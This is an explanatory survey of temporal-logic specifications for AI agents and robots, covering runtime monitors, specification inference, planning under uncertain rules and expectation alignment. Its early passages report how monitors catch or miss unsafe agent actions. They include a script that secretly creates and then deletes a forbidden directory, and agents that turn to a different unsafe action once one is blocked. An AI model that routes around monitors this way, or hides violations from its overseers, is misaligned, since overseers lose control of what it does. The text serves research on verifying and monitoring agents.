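Language-model agents act by calling tools to read files, run programs and send messages. The sequence of calls and their results is a history, so temporal formulas can state rules for it. Dantas and colleagues define a safe plan as one whose history satisfies a temporal formula interpreted over finite histories. One of their examples is a rule that authentication must come before access to data.

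Even this rule is easy to write incorrectly. "Not access until authenticate" is false for an agent that needs no data and so never logs in. The formula "always (if access then once authenticate)" avoids this problem by referring to the past, where "once φ" means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier instant.

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RAS-Eval, a system that uses such formulas to test agents. In one example, an agent editing documents runs a script called audit.py, which secretly creates a forbidden directory. A later step deletes the directory. The agent's log records only that it ran the script, and the final state is clean, so an evaluator who checked only the log and the final state would miss the violation. RAS-Eval checks the relevant facts after every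 step, so a rule that the directory must never exist becomes false as soon as the directory appears.

RAS-Eval records each run as a finite history and then extends it with a final state that repeats forever. In that state, facts about files and programs keep their last values, but no tool is called. A rule such as "always eventually the agent makes a backup" is therefore false of every run, however many backups the agent makes, while "always eventually a backup file exists" is true whenever one exists at the end. Anyone writing rules for the system has to know this, because the two rules sound almost alike.

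A monitor can also use a rule to stop an agent while it is working, but the history is then unfinished. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) describes a logic with three verdicts: true whatever happens next, false whatever happens next, and unknown. "No access before authentication" becomes false at the first unauthorised access, so a monitor can block that step. "Eventually log out" remains unknown until the agent logs out, since it could always do so later. No single action breaks this second rule, so a monitor that only blocks actions cannot enforce it.

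Dantas and colleagues report that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce rules, and that in one study of household agents it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. The guarantees from monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents found another.

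All of these systems need somebody to supply the formulas. Fu and colleagues use language-model agents for much of this work. One agent generates ordinary tasks, a second derives formulas that define completing them, and a third creates attacks guided by security rules. The benchmark has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks. The researchers chose formulas partly because language models are unreliable judges, whereas a model checker always gives the same verdict on the same history. But if a language model wrote the wrong formula, the checker will repeat the same wrong verdict every time. Fu and colleagues point out that a flawed formula needs correcting only once, though somebody has to notice the flaw first.

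In a survey of 38 studies from 2022 to 2026, Dantas and colleagues conclude that specification is the bottleneck for the whole approach. A verifier can prove that a plan obeys a rule, but if the rule is a mistranslation, the proof gives false assurance. They rank translating requirements without changing their meaning among the most important open problems. They also warn that the evidence is thin. They give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest of four grades of certainty because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

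## Planning while unsure which formula is right

A sentence can translate into several plausible formulas, and its author may be unable to say which is right. A robot can assign probabilities to several formulas and plan with all of them. Researchers at MIT developed this approach with a robot that lays a dinner table. The robot watches people do the task, infers which rules they seem to follow, and works out its own way of doing it.

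### Inferring rules from demonstrations

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, consider only formulas that combine three kinds of rule:

- something must always be true, such as "the hands are clear of the centrepiece";
- something must eventually be true, such as "the bowl is in place";
- one step must come before another, such as "no bowl until the plate is in place".

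Bayes' theorem multiplies each possible formula's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these demonstrations if the formula were correct. Nobody knows exactly how people would behave under each formula, so the method approximates the likelihood. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with N rules, the likelihood is proportional to 2ᴺ. If it breaks any of the rules, the likelihood is much lower.

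A strict formula therefore becomes more probable relative to a looser one with every demonstration that satisfies both. Suppose "place the bowl" and "place the bowl, but only after the plate" are equally probable at first. The second has one more rule, so its odds double with each demonstration in which the plate goes down before the bowl. After five such demonstrations, the odds are 32 to 1 in its favor. This is sensible if the order matters, since the same order is unlikely to occur five times by chance. But if the person places the plate first only out of habit, the robot will learn an ordering rule that isn't part of the task.

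Six people gave 71 demonstrations of laying a table with up to eight pieces. The true formula required them to avoid the centrepiece, to place every piece the meal called for, and to put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With one choice of prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With another prior, which favoured long chains of steps, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon, a rule that only four demonstrations had broken. A robot with this rule would still lay the table correctly, but if somebody took the fork away, it could not place the spoon either.

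### Four criteria

A history either satisfies a single formula or doesn't, but there is no obvious standard for satisfying a whole distribution. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, propose four:

- Most likely: satisfy the most probable formula and ignore the others.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: make the total probability of the satisfied formulas as high as possible.
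- Chance constrained: choose a risk level δ, keep the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and apply minimum regret to those.

Suppose the robot is considering three formulas. Formula A is "place the bowl", B is "place the small plate and never the bowl", and C is "place the fork and never the bowl". The robot can satisfy A by placing the bowl, or both B and C by placing the small plate and the fork without the bowl, but no plan satisfies all three. The first row of the table uses probabilities from an example by Shah and colleagues.

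| Probabilities of A, B, C | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | bowl | plate and fork | bowl | bowl |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | bowl | plate and fork | plate and fork | bowl |

In the first row, maximum coverage picks a plan that has only a 20% chance of being right, because that plan satisfies two formulas instead of one. Shah and colleagues recommend this criterion when each formula comes from a different expert, since the count is then the number of experts whose formulas the plan satisfies. They recommend minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations, where the count depends on how many variants of the same idea are on the list.

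The second row shows a problem with the chance-constrained criterion. A and B together have a probability of 0.75, so the robot drops C. It cannot satisfy both A and B, so it chooses A. This plan has a 60% chance of being wrong. The researchers describe δ as the maximum probability of failure, but that is true only if one plan satisfies all the remaining formulas. Otherwise, δ limits only the chance that the robot has dropped the right formula.

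### Twenty thousand tables

To test the criteria, Shah and colleagues used the formulas inferred from 30 of the demonstrations, because that distribution was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. They converted the formulas into a single reward machine and trained a robot in simulation, where each attempt to place a piece had an 80% chance of success. The machine for all 25 formulas had 3,025 states. Combined with the 256 possible states of the table, that made 774,400 states for the robot to learn about.

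The eight pieces can be placed in 6,720 correct orders. For each criterion except maximum coverage, the researchers ran the trained robot 20 times on a real table and 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Correct runs on the real table | Rule violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 20 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
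| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 12 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the robot that followed it went wrong about half the time, as expected if it ordered two pieces at random. Using three formulas removed almost all the errors and needed a machine with only 353 states. Minimizing regret was the safest approach but the least flexible, because it made the robot follow many unintended rules.

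### Asking by doing

A robot that plans to minimize regret may follow an unnecessary rule indefinitely. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to "place the bowl and never the fork", and 0.3 to the same formula with the extra rule that the plate comes before the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, so the robot always places the plate, although it probably doesn't have to.

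In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot learns which formula is right by performing a plan that the user then accepts or rejects. It chooses the plan whose estimated chance of being acceptable is closest to 50%. In this example, it places only the bowl, which it estimates is 70% likely to be acceptable. If the user accepts, the extra rule is almost certainly false, and if the user objects, the rule is almost certainly true.

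In simulations, the researchers compared three ways to learn from the same number of examples: demonstrations alone, two demonstrations followed by queries of this kind, and two demonstrations followed by random plans for the user to judge. They measured how many rules the inferred and true formulas shared, as a fraction of all the rules in either. The chosen queries gave the best median result, and their lead grew with the number of examples. Robots that learned only from demonstrations ended up about as confident but less accurate. The researchers suspect that repeated, identical demonstrations had made them confident in rules that were too strict.

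Then 27 people each taught a real robot with two demonstrations and answers to three queries. After each person's teaching, the robot laid the table correctly in all three test runs, but the most probable formula matched the true one for only 16 of the 27 people. On the task where some pieces were optional, it did so for two of the six people. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how much the queries contributed.

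The robot asks for the user's judgment by carrying out a plan that it thinks may well be unacceptable. This is harmless with a bowl, but the patrol robot would have to shut a technician in the server room to learn whether that was acceptable, so it would need to describe or simulate the plan instead. The user also has to watch each plan to the end before judging it. The method from De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues for handling goals that arrive during a plan could let an agent act on a correction sooner, but somebody would still have to turn the correction into a formula.

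### Learning from good and bad plans

People can also judge plans that a planner has generated. In *Learning Temporal Plan Preferences from Examples*, Seimetz, Eifler and Hoffmann (2021) imagine a user who thinks about one preference at a time and marks each plan as good or bad. A program then searches for the smallest LTLf formula that is true of every good plan and false of every bad one. The size of a formula is its number of subformulas, so "eventually a" has size 2 and "not b until a" has size 4. Unlike the table-setting method, the search isn't limited to a few kinds of rule. But the formula has to fit every example, so one wrong label can change the result.

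The researchers used hidden formulas in place of users. They filled in 14 common patterns, such as "never a" and "a before b", with random facts from 40 planning problems in four domains: stacking blocks with two hands, delivering packages, exploring with planetary rovers, and buying goods at markets. This gave 1,284 problem-formula pairs. For each pair, they generated up to 50 plans with each of four methods and labelled the plans according to the hidden formula. The program succeeded if it found the hidden formula or one that was true of exactly the same plans in that problem.

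The program needs at least one good plan and one bad one, so it could not start on about half or more of the 1,284 pairs, depending on how the plans were generated. A method that took the lowest-cost plans produced both kinds for only 205 pairs, since many of its plans were the same actions in a different order. The most successful method, which looked for plans that differed from each other, produced both kinds for 659. Where the program could start, it recovered a large share of the formulas of size 2 or 3, but less than a quarter of the larger ones.

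To find out why, the researchers gave the plan generators the hidden formula and had them produce up to 25 good and 25 bad plans. The results improved greatly, even for large formulas. On problems that the three best methods could all solve, a simple randomised search then needed a median of at most ten examples, whatever the size of the formula. The main difficulty was therefore finding informative examples without knowing what the user wants.

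The study gives no success rates by domain, but some of its examples show how a learned formula can count as a success and still fail in another problem. In one delivery problem, the hidden preference was "at some point package 1 is in truck 1, or truck 1 is at location 5". The program learned "at some point package 1 is in truck 1", which counts as a success because the two formulas are equivalent in that problem. In another problem, where the truck could reach location 5 without the package, the learned formula would reject good plans.

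In one of the block problems, the hidden preference was that hand 0 never hold block 2 and hand 1 never hold block 0. The program learned "hand 0 does not hold block 2 until it holds block 0", which allows hand 0 to pick up block 2 later. Seimetz and colleagues acknowledge that a user would struggle to see how the two formulas are related.

### Offering a choice

The user does not have to read a formula if the planner can offer a short list of plans to choose from. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) proposes making the listed plans as different from each other as possible when the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences. Suppose there are five plans: two that the user likes best, two in the middle and one at the bottom. A random pair of plans from different levels includes a favourite three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time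 for a random pair from the same level.

The planner doesn't know the levels, so it has to use some measure of how much two plans differ. One such measure is

δ(p, p′) = 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|,

where A and A′ are the sets of actions in the two plans. For temporal preferences, this can miss the difference that matters. The patrol histories h1 and h2 consist of the same four moves in a different order, so their distance is 0, although in h2 the robot shuts the technician in. A second measure compares the states that the plans pass through, step by step, and gives a distance of 0.425. A third compares the causal links between actions, meaning which action makes which later one possible.

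Sometimes the planner knows what the user cares about but not how much each thing matters. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, a plan's score is w × time + (1 − w) × cost, where w is an unknown weight between 0 and 1 and lower scores are better.

| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Cost | 25 | 22 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 14 | 5 |

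Plan 7 is best if w is below 0.67, plan 3 if w is between 0.67 and 0.77, and plan 1 if w is above 0.77. The other four are never best. The researchers rate a list of plans by the average score of its best plan over all possible weights, where lower is better. If every weight is equally likely, plan 7 alone gets 8.5, plans 1 and 7 together get 7.36, and all three get 7.32, so a user who looks at only plans 1 and 7 loses very little.

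This would suit the hospital robot's designer, who had to guess how many late parcels were as bad as one disturbance of the ward. The planner could offer one route through the ward and one around it, but someone would have to choose between them for each delivery round unless the planner learned from earlier choices.

### Reading an objective as evidence

The objective a user writes is also evidence of what they expect to happen. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats a reward function as the user's attempt to bring about certain behaviour, given their beliefs about the agent, which may be wrong.

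In the simplest example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user is mistaken about which is which. Any reward that would make the agent press the correct switch looks wrong to the user. No single reward therefore works in both the user's model and the real one, so a method that searches for the user's "true" reward cannot help. But the user's expectation that the agent will end up in the safe state applies equally well in both models.

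Formally, an expectation is a triple ⟨S, relation, k⟩ that limits how often the agent visits the states in S, with later visits counting for less. "Never enter the server room" becomes ⟨{server room}, =, 0⟩. Three definitions build on this:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the user thinks the agent might choose would meet all the expectations in the user's model.
- Such a reward is mis-specified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real model breaks an expectation there.
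- A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in the real model.

The agent doesn't know the expectations, but it can narrow them down. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for the case where the user wants the agent to visit some states and avoid others, and expects it to act optimally:

1. In the user's model, list every state that no optimal policy visits. All the states that the user wants the agent to avoid must be on this list, because otherwise the user would have expected the reward to lead the agent into one of them.
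2. List every state that all optimal policies visit. All the states that the user wants the agent to visit must be on this second list.
3. In the real model, look for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If one exists, use it without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, find the policy that comes closest, and ask the user about the states where it falls short. If the user confirms a requirement, it becomes a hard constraint, and if not, the agent drops it. Then return to step 3, and stop if the confirmed requirements are impossible to meet.

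Suppose a courier robot gets a reward for reaching room B. The user thinks the shortest route goes through room A, but the door between A and B is locked, so the robot can only reach B through room C. C is on the list of rooms to avoid, and A and B are on the list of rooms to visit. A robot that simply maximised its reward would go through C. The courier robot instead first asks whether it has to visit B and avoid C. It may also make a pointless trip into A, because the algorithm doesn't ask about requirements it can meet.

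Each search is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. As printed, the program requires the agent to visit each state on the second list at least zero times in expectation, which every policy does, so a working version needs a small positive number in place of zero. Even then, the requirement is weak, because a policy that reaches the goal one time in a hundred still meets it.

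The researchers tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with a user's model that was slightly wrong in each. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of a true one and cannot ask questions. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by inverse reward design |
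|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan report that their algorithm is guaranteed to break no expectations. But the simulated user answered every question correctly, and the algorithm had an exact copy of the user's model. An appendix extends the algorithm to users who do not expect optimal behaviour. The first list then includes every state that at least one good enough policy avoids, and the second includes every state that at least one such policy visits. Many states will be on both lists, so the agent may have to ask many more questions.

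### When no candidate is right

These methods can find the right formula only if it is among the candidates. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues left out a prior because it gave the true formula zero probability. They knew this because they had written the true formula themselves, which nobody can do for a real user.

Leaving out the right formula sometimes does little harm. In the table-setting experiment, the right formula was the fourth most probable, so the robot that planned with the three most probable formulas did not have it. That robot still broke the rules only 13 times in 20,000 runs, presumably because the three formulas together contained all the important rules. The robot that planned with one formula also lacked the right one, and it broke the rules 10,080 times.

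With expectation alignment, an agent that is wrong about the user's model can rule out the right candidate. If the courier robot wrongly assumes that its user expects it to go through C, it leaves C off the list of states to avoid. It then goes through C without asking, even if C is the one room the user wanted it to stay out of.

Seimetz and colleagues' program can find any LTLf formula, but only over the fluents it has. Suppose the patrol robot has no fluent for whether somebody is in C. A user may mark one day's patrol as good and the next day's as bad, although the robot's fluents are identical in both. No formula fits both labels, so the program tries larger and larger formulas until it runs out of time, which at least alerts the user that something is missing.

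A probabilistic method gives no such warning, because its probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the user wants either a fork or chopsticks on the table, but not both, and the only candidate formulas require a fork, chopsticks, both or neither. If five demonstrations have a fork and five have chopsticks, only the formula that requires neither fits all ten, and more demonstrations make the robot more certain of it. If the robot follows the most likely formula, it may lay one, both or neither. If it uses minimum regret, it lays both every time, because that also satisfies the formulas it considers very improbable.

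Queries may not reveal the mistake. The robot is almost sure that a table without cutlery is acceptable, so it has no reason to ask about one. A random plan could expose the mistake if the user rejected it. Random queries did worse in Shah and colleagues' simulations, but the researchers drew every true formula from the robot's prior, so the true formula was always among the candidates.
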